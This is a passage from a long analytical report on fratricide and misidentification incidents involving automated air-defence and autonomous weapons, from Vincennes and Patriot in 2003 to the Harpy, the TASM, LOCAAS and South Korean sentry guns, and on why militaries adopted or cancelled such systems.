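The captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire, and he fired after several minutes of warnings. When the aircraft was 28 nautical miles away, the crew of Vincennes told the regional commander that they intended to shoot at 20 miles. The commander agreed but told them to warn the aircraft first. At 20 miles Rogers held off, because the ship had detected none of the radar signals a fighter might send out. An officer stood up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. At about 10 miles Rogers turned the firing key, and another crew member pressed a button marked "firing authorize".

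The shot at the airliner was not automatic, although Vincennes was one of the most automated ships in the world. One weapon on board, a Phalanx, was in an automatic mode, but the crew had set it to hold fire and the airliner was far beyond its range.

The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported the leaked findings similarly. That conclusion is right about the radar but understates the equipment's other shortcomings. The large screens in front of the senior officers could not show altitude as it changed, so Rogers relied on spoken reports. The officer who reported a descent could have checked it on a smaller readout directly ahead but didn't. Aegis also could not tell an airliner from a fighter by its size. Crowe pointed out that the navy had never advertised it as able to identify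 aircraft types.

Crowe doubted that the false reports of a descent changed the outcome, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought they might have been pivotal. Crist's view seems more persuasive, because Rogers had already declined to fire once and the reports began only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to shoot.

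On the USS Sides, a less automated American frigate 18 miles away, crew members read an ordinary transponder code from the aircraft and took it for a regular passenger flight, and the captain judged that it was no threat. This does not show that less automation would have prevented the mistake, because Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading towards the frigate.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that automation in air defence has turned operators into passive supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". The Vincennes crew was overloaded rather than passive. Its mistake was also the opposite of automation bias, since it acted on what people said when the computer had better information. In 2003, Patriot missile crews in Iraq made the more familiar mistake of trusting the machine.

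The navy was investigating itself, so there is reason for caution about its opinions, including the claim that Iran shared the blame. The recorded flight path is more reliable, because witnesses on Sides supported it and it contradicted the navy's first account. Crowe had originally told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

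Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe wanted the navy to study how the large screens could show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The investigators recommended strengthening the position of the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence. Nobody faced disciplinary action. Carlucci withdrew the only letter of censure, which Crist had issued to the officer who passed on the altitude reports without checking them.

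### When Phalanx hit the wrong target

In October 1989, during an exercise off the American east coast, the Phalanx gun on USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired again as the drone fell towards the sea. Some rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri. Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar. The frigate USS Jarrett was a few kilometres away with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit Missouri but killed nobody. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the Iraqi missile that threatened the ships.

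In the third accident, in June 1996, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri during an exercise in the Pacific. Yūgiri's Phalanx hit the aircraft instead, and its two crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire before the A-6 was out of the gun's range.

In 1989 and 1991 the Phalanx gun followed its rules in situations that the rules did not cover well. A falling drone is still moving towards the ship, and the three tests take no account of a friendly ship behind the target. In 1996 a person switched the gun to firing at the wrong moment. Once the gun started firing, nobody could have stopped the first burst in time. The crew of the Vincennes, by contrast, had minutes to assess the situation but misjudged it.

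No change in doctrine after the Missouri or Yūgiri accidents has become public. The finding about Yūgiri suggests an obvious change in procedure, which is to wait to fire until the towing aircraft is clear. Hall (2017), an analyst for the Joint Staff, writes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that the record of the American defences that use lethal force by themselves shows a need for safeguards against civilian deaths, fratricide and premature firing.

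Three known accidents in more than forty years is few for a gun on so many ships, but navies do not publish how many hours their guns spend in automatic mode. If crews avoid that mode when friendly aircraft are nearby, as Brindel said the Stark's crew did, part of the good record comes from leaving automatic mode off.

### The Red Sea and USS Gettysburg

From late 2023, Houthi forces in Yemen attacked ships in the Red Sea with missiles and drones. Western warships stopped most of these weapons at long range with their own missiles. In January 2024, one cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely, which shot it down with Phalanx, a gun the navy had bought four decades earlier for this kind of emergency.

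On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first missile shot down one jet, and the second missed the other. Both crew members of the downed jet survived, one with minor injuries, according to ABC News' *Two US Navy pilots shot down over Red Sea*. Militarnyi's *Fighter Jets Mistaken for Missiles* reports that Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles. The carrier's group had just shot down two real cruise missiles and two drones, which may help explain the mistake, according to the navy's summary in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

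The navy's investigators nevertheless considered the shooting avoidable. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind it. In a statement quoted by Janes, the navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, poor cohesion within the group, and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser. Backup here means crew members challenging a decision that looks wrong. These causes suggest that people misidentified the target, as on Vincennes, and that the launch was not automatic.

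The pressure of combat does not fully explain the error. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the group operated under continuous threat from missiles and drones, but officials insisted the accident was preventable. The U.S. Navy mentioned "accountability actions" in its published summary without details, and its vice chief, Admiral Jim Kilby, called for continued investment in people.

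## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. It does a similar job on land to the one Aegis does at sea, and in the late 1960s the Pentagon looked into combining the two projects, according to Montgomery's *Trust in the Machine* (2019). Two soldiers in a truck-mounted control station run each battery's radar and launchers, and several batteries report to a battalion command centre. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American batteries fired at nine Iraqi missiles and two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. An American pilot also attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to the pilot's jet.

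### How automatic mode became normal

Patriot entered service in January 1984 as a weapon against aircraft. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

The rules for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, heard this from one of the manufacturer's engineers. No friendly aircraft fly at the edge of space, and commanders in a nuclear war would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes. Patriot, however, searches lower airspace, where many friendly aircraft fly. The Army's initial guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

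The guidance lost its force when the Army began using Patriot against ballistic missiles as well. A rocket carries these missiles high into the air, and they fall on their targets faster than sound. Upgrades for this role began in 1988. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army owned just two of the newest interceptors, according to a recollection published by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. In early 1991, crews fired Patriots at Iraqi Scud missiles in automatic mode because each engagement had too many steps for a person to complete in time.

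The Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed that up to 80 per cent of these shots had succeeded. Congressional auditors later found that Patriots had stopped no more than four of 47 Scuds, or 9 per cent, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC report copied on NBC News Clone. By then the Army had taken the war as proof that automatic mode worked. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning about over-reliance on automation. The Army cut training and staffed crews with less experienced soldiers. In a briefing after the 2003 war, the Army conceded that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

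In 2003, Patriot crews could fire at ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They had no orders to defend against aircraft. Both aircraft they shot down appeared on their screens as missiles.

### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), traced the mistake to the software's criteria for identifying such missiles. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should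 have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The software also factored in whether an object answered a radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sent an encrypted version of this query and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributing cause, although a transponder without power would probably not have answered an unencrypted query either.

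The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was working without its headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself.

According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and the witnesses' statements. FlightGlobal reports that the crew members were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited,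 the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

### The F-16 that fired back

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The pilot had only seconds to decide whose radar it was. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot may have mistaken it for an Iraqi radar and "did the right thing".

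Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, did not announce how the battery's software had classified the F-16, or whether the jet's transponder had replied. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortars and left the battery in automatic mode. If so, nobody was supervising it. But Robert Riggs, a reporter who was there, recalled in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database that people at the site mistook the HARM's explosion for mortar fire. The story about the crew taking cover may have come from that mistake.

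The air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, wrote that several other pilots had to release chaff, turn hard and call for help to make a Patriot radar break its lock.

### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the batteries could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

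The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery reported his jet as an Iraqi missile. The battalion command centre also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, detected the jet and concluded that the supposed missile was aimed at the battery itself. Each unit's report made the other units more confident that they were tracking a missile.

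An officer at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or forgot that the battery was in automatic mode. The battery fired as soon as a launcher was ready. White saw two missiles rise and tried to evade them, but they destroyed the jet in less than ten seconds and killed him.

The battery's crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) cites unnamed sources who said the crew fired before anyone checked. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's software also misidentified the F/A-18 flown by White's companion as a missile. That crew had more time, and despite orders to launch, its officers waited, checked the flight data and did not fire. If the account is accurate, a brief check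 might have saved White too.

Central Command said that the crews had mistaken an aircraft for a missile. In Hawley's slightly different account, radar interference produced a track where there was nothing, and the interceptor, which searched for a missile with its own radar in the last part of its flight, detected the F/A-18 instead. If he is right, a working transponder could hardly have helped, because there was no aircraft at the false track's position to reply.

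Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested how such tracks could arise in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If it picks up a neighbouring radar's pulse bouncing off an aircraft, the timing is wrong. An error of 100 microseconds would put a false object roughly 15 kilometres nearer or farther than the aircraft, because radio waves travel 30 kilometres in that time and the radar halves the distance to allow for the return trip. When two batteries reported the same missile, each might therefore have been tracking a false object produced by the other's radar.

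Nobody can settle the question, because Riggs found that none of the battalion's data recorders had been working. A battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, but the Army had not warned the units in Kuwait. Riggs had watched a Raytheon employee burst into an operations centre in Kuwait, shouting at soldiers not to shoot at what turned out to be a Navy jet.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had followed their training. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would not discipline anyone.

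### Two shootings, several rates

According to Hawley, two of the 11 engagements by American batteries, or 18 per cent, were of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, compared the incidents with the 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. By that measure, Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 flights. The British inquiry noted that the Tornado was the only aircraft the Royal Air Force lost in the war, but did not calculate a rate.

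The rate per flight measures how dangerous it was to fly near the batteries. The rate per engagement is a better measure of how well the weapon chose targets, because it counts only the occasions when a battery fired. But there were so few engagements that one fewer mistake would have made that rate one in ten. Every aircraft the Patriots fired at was friendly, which neither rate shows.

The numbers of friendly flights and enemy missiles help explain what went wrong. Suppose the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and never missed a real missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would have raised about four false alarms and nine genuine ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. With 900 enemy missiles and the same number of flights, fewer than one alarm in 200 would have been false. The Science Board made this point in general terms, noting that crews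 had learned to trust the software because they would need to in a heavy missile attack, but that in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

### Automation bias and the trouble with supervising

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry reports, interviewed staff and watched crews train. The team found that a series of tests before the war had shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but the results had not reached the crews. Their units had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system without question.

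Hawley concluded that the crews had shown automation bias. People with this bias watch a machine less carefully, because it is nearly always right and checking it seems a waste of effort. They also tend to do whatever it recommends when they have to decide. The crew of USS Vincennes had made the opposite mistake before shooting down Iran Air 655.

Hawley argues that a more automatic weapon needs more training, though the Army had assumed it would need less. A soldier who works a weapon by hand practises the job every time, while a supervisor mostly watches and loses the skills. Yet to catch a mistake, the supervisor has to know what is happening in the air and how the software reaches its conclusions. The moments that call for intervention are also rare and strange, so they are hard to rehearse. The Army's own inquiry had criticised its training for "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot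 was too deadly a weapon for crews with so little preparation.

Hawley's account is a case study backed by research from other fields, not an experiment that compared crews with different amounts of training. Hindsight could have shaped it, although he had made much the same argument in 1992. He got some further support from a 2006 test of new Patriot software, which the Army had written to correct the problems of 2003. Simulated fratricides, or mistaken attacks on one's own side, were still "all-too-frequent". The unit's preparation had gone badly, so the test is better evidence for his point about training than for how well the software worked.

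By 2017, Hawley was no longer sure what adequate training for such a job would be, because people are so bad at staying alert when nothing happens. He also wrote that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. This is a serious problem for the category of operator-supervised weapons, which depends on the operator noticing a mistake in time to stop it.

### The case for Patriot

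The same batteries also protected people. The Defense Science Board found that Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight of the engagements as definite successes and one as probable, and called the missile defence "a substantial success". None of the missiles killed anyone or did any damage. A crew that had to approve each step might have stopped fewer. Hawley himself accepts automatic mode against a large missile attack, which would overwhelm human operators.

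Montgomery, a US Navy officer, warns that waiting for a person to approve a launch is also risky, because a supersonic missile could hit the ship before anyone reacts. On Aegis ships, a keyed switch blocks every launch until a person turns it, partly because sailors do not trust the software enough to let it fire alone. The shooting by USS Gettysburg in 2024 suggests that human approval does not prevent fratricide either.

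Patriot's defenders can also blame the identification equipment. Central Command attributed the Tornado's loss to its failed transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that an encrypted reply would have prevented the shot. The Science Board said the encrypted system had performed "very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

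This defence works much better for the Tornado than for the F/A-18. Even for the Tornado, the British inquiry listed seven other contributing causes, among them the software's broad criteria, the rules for firing and the crew's training. Transponders sometimes fail, so a weapon that treats a missing reply as a sign of an enemy needs another way to catch the error. For the F/A-18, the standby order was meant to be that safeguard, but it failed because the officer who lifted it did not realise what automatic mode would do next.

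### What changed afterwards

The quickest change after White's death came from the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field. It forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands, so the order in effect removed Patriot from the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop, so it never became clear how much the restriction weakened missile defence. Similar limits were still in place in 2017.

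The Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted identification system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control over each engagement. The British inquiry led to recommendations that every aircraft test its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that Tornado cockpits give a warning when the transponder fails. In December 2004 the U.S. Army said it had modified Patriot's hardware, software and procedures. The Army also tried a larger command post, modelled on the operations room of an Aegis cruiser, because two people in a van could no longer be expected to manage an engagement.

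Training changed less. In 2017 Hawley reported that instructors now used incidents like those of 2003 and showed soldiers how to question the software's classifications. But courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in software tests, especially when events departed from the script.

The restriction makes Patriot's later record hard to interpret, because a crew that needs outside permission to fire has fewer chances to make a mistake on its own. It can also be difficult to establish which weapon caused a loss. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E jets, whose six crew members all survived. The first official statement, quoted in DefenseMirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in “Friendly Fire”*, attributed the losses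 to Kuwait's air defences, which include Patriots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* then reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected instead. In August 2024, according to DefenseMirror, Ukraine was investigating whether one of its Patriot batteries had shot down one of its own F-16s.

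## Weapons that search for their own targets: some adopted, others withdrawn or never used

Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot wait for targets to approach, but a smaller group of weapons goes out to look for them. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of only four loitering munitions in service, all Israeli, that could find, track and attack a target with no help after launch. The United States, Germany and Britain had worked on similar weapons and cancelled them. The US Navy had also bought and later withdrawn a missile that searched for ships. Doubts about autonomy contributed to some of these decisions, but so did rising costs and a lack of information about where the targets were.

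### The Harpy and the Harop

During its 1982 war in Lebanon, Israel attacked enemy air defences very successfully with decoy drones and radar-homing missiles. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) built on that experience to develop the Harpy. A radar crew can often protect itself from a fast missile by switching off the radar until the missile has passed. But a Harpy can stay overhead for hours, so the crew has to either risk an attack or leave the radar off and lose the use of it.

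Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* describes a typical mission. Soldiers program each drone with a route and a patrol area, and a rocket launches it from a container on a truck. In the patrol area, its receiver scans for radar signals, and its computer compares each one with a stored library of enemy radars. If a signal matches, the Harpy dives almost vertically towards the source and explodes just above it, which does the most damage to the antenna. If the radar shuts down during the dive, the Harpy can break off and resume its patrol. If it finds no target, it destroys itself over a place the soldiers chose beforehand. A battery of three trucks can launch 54 Harpys.

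Air-defence radars suited this kind of weapon because they broadcast a signal that a fairly simple receiver can recognise, and because civilians don't own them. Bode and Watts (2023) argue similarly in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that armoured vehicles are very unlikely to be in civilian use, so it may be reasonable for software to treat them as military targets. A bridge or a person, however, may be a lawful target at one moment and not at another.

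A radar signal doesn't show who is standing near the antenna, and it may not show which side the radar belongs to, because opposing armies may own the same model. In Iraq in 2003, an American pilot fired a radar-homing missile at an American Patriot battery. A Harpy with the wrong entry in its library could also attack a friendly radar, and nobody would be watching to stop it.

*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users of the Harpy. In the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, defence analyst T. X. Hammes says more than ten countries use it but doesn't name them. South Korea bought 100 Harpys for $52 million, or $520,000 each, according to *Warplanes* (Cole, 2000). Cole adds that the US Air Force wanted to use Harpys in the 1999 Kosovo war but could not, because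 their range and warhead meant they counted as cruise missiles under a treaty with the Soviet Union.

China bought its Harpys in 1994 for around $55 million, according to Wikipedia's *IAI Harpy*, and returned them to Israel for an upgrade ten years later. The Pentagon objected that Israel was helping China modernise its weapons. Neither this dispute nor the treaty problem was about the Harpy choosing its own targets.

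IAI's *HARPY* (2025) still advertises the drone as "fully autonomous" and claims unmatched success in combat, but names no battles. There is no published count of the drone's attacks or mistakes. We can therefore count the Harpy as a clear case of adoption, but can't use it to estimate an accident rate.

Its successor, the Harop, has cameras and a satellite link. An operator can study the pictures and select a target while the drone circles, according to FlightGlobal. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) says the operator can also abort an attack, and lists command posts, supply depots and tanks among the possible targets.

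IAI therefore gave the operator a role when it widened the range of targets. A supply depot has no radar signal to match against a library, so someone has to look at it. This need seems to explain the change better than a general objection to autonomy, since IAI kept selling the Harpy. Boulanin and Verbruggen also found that the Harop kept a fully autonomous mode, apparently only for attacking radars.

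In April 2016, Azerbaijan used Harops to hit six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, including a bus full of volunteers. An operator was reportedly in control, so a count of autonomous weapons based on this use would exclude the Harop, although a count based on capability would include it.

### The Tomahawk that hunted ships

The first non-nuclear version of the US Navy's Tomahawk, a missile best known for attacking targets on land, was meant to sink ships. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, or TASM, entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The navy bought more than 500, according to the institute's *Antiship Missiles Create New Challenges*. They had a range of about 250 nautical miles (460 kilometres), far beyond any ship's radar horizon.

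A TASM could take half an hour to arrive. In that time a fast warship could move 15 nautical miles, as the naval aviator Glynn points out in *Airborne Over The Horizon Targeting Options to Enable Distributed Lethality*. If the firing crew did not know which way the ship had gone, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres.

The crew's information was also out of date before they fired. The navy combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders, and usually got them to the firing ship in under an hour, according to Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2*. If a report was an hour old at launch, a ship moving at 30 knots could be 45 nautical miles from its reported position when the missile arrived, 90 minutes after the report. The circle would then be nine times as large, or about 22,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Wales. Knowing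 the target's course would narrow the search, but only if the ship did not turn.

To make up for this uncertainty, the missile flew a search pattern and used its own radar to find a ship. If a neutral ship was closer than the enemy when the radar came on, the missile could attack the neutral ship instead. A receiver that recognised the intended target's radar could guard against this, but only if the target had its radar on.

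Naval Gazing reports a simulation from the 1980s that shows how often the search could go wrong:

| Result | Missiles | Share of the 139 fired |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the intended target | 17 | 12% |
| Hit another enemy ship | 53 | 38% |
| Hit a neutral ship | 8 | 6% |
| Hit none of these | 61 | 44% |

The navy wanted 90 per cent of the missiles to hit the intended target. In the simulation, about one in ten of the missiles that hit a ship hit a neutral one. That proportion would depend heavily on the amount of civilian traffic simulated, which the blog does not give, so it is a poor guide to the risk to neutral ships in any particular stretch of sea.

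A TASM fired at a particular cruiser was semi-autonomous, even if it then hit something else, but one sent to search an area for any Soviet warship was autonomous.

Congress's auditors had warned about the missile before it entered service. GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981) found that nobody had officially approved the need for its mission and that the threat was relatively low. The navy was especially weak at identifying ships beyond the horizon. The programme would cost about $4.4 million per missile, five times as much as the shorter-range Harpoon. A 1985 U.S. Naval Institute article asked whether the navy had spent millions on a missile "that we cannot use at sea".

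The navy withdrew the TASM in the 1990s (in 1994, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*) and converted the missiles to attack land targets. Naval officers told Paul Scharre that the doctrine for using it was never well understood. Glynn gives more weight to the collapse of the Soviet Union and the budget cuts that followed. These explanations are compatible, because the missile was usable only where there was no neutral shipping, or in a war so large that commanders would accept hitting some, and after the Cold War such a war seemed unlikely.

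The TASM therefore seems to have been withdrawn because it lacked a mission. Autonomy contributed, since the mission was so narrow partly because the missile might choose the wrong ship. The TASM entered service but did not stay, so whether it counts as a success depends on which of these is being measured. There is no public record of anyone firing one in combat, so it provides no data for an accident rate.

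The network the navy built to aim the TASM proved more useful than the missile. During the Gulf War, coalition navies used the network to direct ships and aircraft towards suspicious vessels, so they did not have to inspect every ship.

### LOCAAS and other cancelled munitions

In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 100 Iraqi mobile missile launchers, probably four times as many as Iraq owned. Researchers could not confirm that any had been destroyed. Barry Watts describes this in a 2007 history of guided weapons for CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington. The launchers came out of hiding just long enough to fire, so aircraft usually arrived too late.

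The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, might have solved this problem. It was a small munition that aircraft could have scattered in large numbers over a wide area. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted each one to have a range of 100 kilometres and search 50 square kilometres with a laser radar. Software would compare the laser's readings with stored signatures of missile launchers, air-defence vehicles and armoured vehicles, and the munition would attack if it found a match. The recognition software worked surprisingly well, although the engineers had expected it to be the hardest part.

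DARPA originally aimed for a price of $33,000 per munition, in 1998 dollars. By late 2005 the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, expected a price of about $75,000 if the Air Force bought 50,000 of them, for a total of $3.75 billion. At that price, a LOCAAS would still have been much cheaper than a cruise missile.

The Air Force also insisted on adding a data link so that a person could supervise the attack. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that LOCAAS had become the service's top priority in armament development, but that its future might depend on putting an operator in the loop. Lockheed Martin then tested LOCAAS successfully with an operator, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but the Air Force never bought it.

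Barry Watts attributed this mainly to senior officers' "cultural reluctance" to accept a truly autonomous weapon. Boulanin and Verbruggen also say that controversy over autonomy was a key reason LOCAAS and similar projects were cancelled, alongside cost and technical problems. But their source for the Air Force's reluctance is Watts's book, so the two accounts are not independent.

His explanation is also incomplete. If the Air Force objected mainly to the lack of human control, the data link should have largely met that objection, yet the Air Force still did not buy the weapon. Doubt about autonomy clearly changed the design of LOCAAS, but it probably was not the only reason for cancelling it. The increase in price may well have been another. The US Army dropped a similar munition at about the same time, and its budget documents show that it was worried about the cost.

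Germany's Taifun and Britain's BLADE also never got beyond development. Boulanin and Verbruggen name four cancelled programmes in all and four munitions in service, an adoption rate of 50 per cent. Three of the four munitions in service belong to the Harpy family, and counting them as one lowers the rate to two in six (33 per cent). Adding the TASM, which was adopted and later withdrawn, and the cancelled American radar-hunter Tacit Rainbow makes it three in eight (38 per cent). Only two of those eight (25 per cent) stayed in service. Secret cancellations probably make the true rates lower.

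### Armed robots in Iraq

In 2007 the US Army sent three tracked robots called SWORDS to Iraq, each armed with a machine gun. A soldier drove the robot by remote control, aimed through its cameras and fired the gun, so SWORDS was not an autonomous weapon and doesn't count toward the base rate for such weapons. Its history shows that poor reliability can limit a robot's use even when a person controls the trigger.

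In 2008 Popular Mechanics reported that Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for the SWORDS robots, had said a gun moved when it was not supposed to. Some people concluded that the Army had pulled the robots out of Iraq after an accident there. The manufacturer replied that the robots were still in Iraq and that the unintended movements had happened in earlier tests, from causes such as a loose wire. There is no public record of a SWORDS robot firing in combat, and the Army did not pay for a larger fleet. The faults may have contributed to that decision, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

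### South Korea's sentry guns

A sentry gun is a fixed gun with cameras that watches a stretch of ground for people. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models: the South Korean SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and Israel's Sentry Tech, which guarded the border with Gaza. The Super aEgis II can supposedly detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. All three recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so they cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian, though the SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise arms raised in surrender.

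Accounts conflict on whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported in 2007 that the gun had an automatic mode in which it could decide to shoot. A spokesman for the manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, told the newspaper Stars and Stripes in 2010 that it could not fire automatically. Boulanin and Verbruggen agree with the manufacturer, and describe a gun that alerted an operator, who could speak to the intruder through its audio equipment and decide whether to fire. Samsung may have offered an automatic mode that South Korea never used, which would explain both accounts.

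Reports also differ on where the gun served. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, South Korea never put it in the demilitarised zone along the border with North Korea, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there. But according to the headline of a Stars and Stripes article they cite, the robots were deployed on the zone, though this may be a loose way of referring to the border area. The army also tried the SGR-A1 in Iraq and Afghanistan, and has since retired it.

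DODAAM originally designed its Super aEgis II gun to carry out every step by itself, from detecting people to warning them aloud and shooting. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire, but kept the fully autonomous mode as an option. DODAAM says every customer uses the password mode. The company has an interest in saying so, and outsiders have little chance of checking the settings of a gun at a foreign air base.

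Customers bought the gun despite their doubts, but those doubts changed how it works. All three known models entered service, so the adoption rate by model is 100 per cent, but it falls to zero if we count only guns whose owners are known to let them fire on their own.

### Why were there so few?

In *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), Scharre wrote that he knew of no weapon in use except the Harpy that loitered over a wide area and attacked targets by itself, even though the Harpy's technology was already decades old. He asked where all the fully autonomous weapons were if they were so valuable. Many people assumed that armed forces would readily use simple ones in places with few civilians.

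Scharre's explanation begins with the limited usefulness of searching weapons. An armed force needs a rough idea of where to send one, and if it knows precisely where the target is, it can use an ordinary homing missile instead. A link to an operator also reduces the risk that a weapon will hit the wrong target, or miss and waste an expensive munition. Without that link, a commander has to trust the software to take account of everything that matters, and decisions to use force often depend on context. Scharre expected enemy jamming to make armed forces choose between relying on the link and trusting the software.

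Experience at sea supports the point about usefulness. In January 2015, a destroyer launched a Tomahawk on a planned route, a surveillance aircraft reported the position of a moving ship, and a control centre sent the missile new data in flight. The missile hit the ship, according to C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015). The navy had dealt with the TASM's problem by giving the missile better information, so it relied less on its own search.

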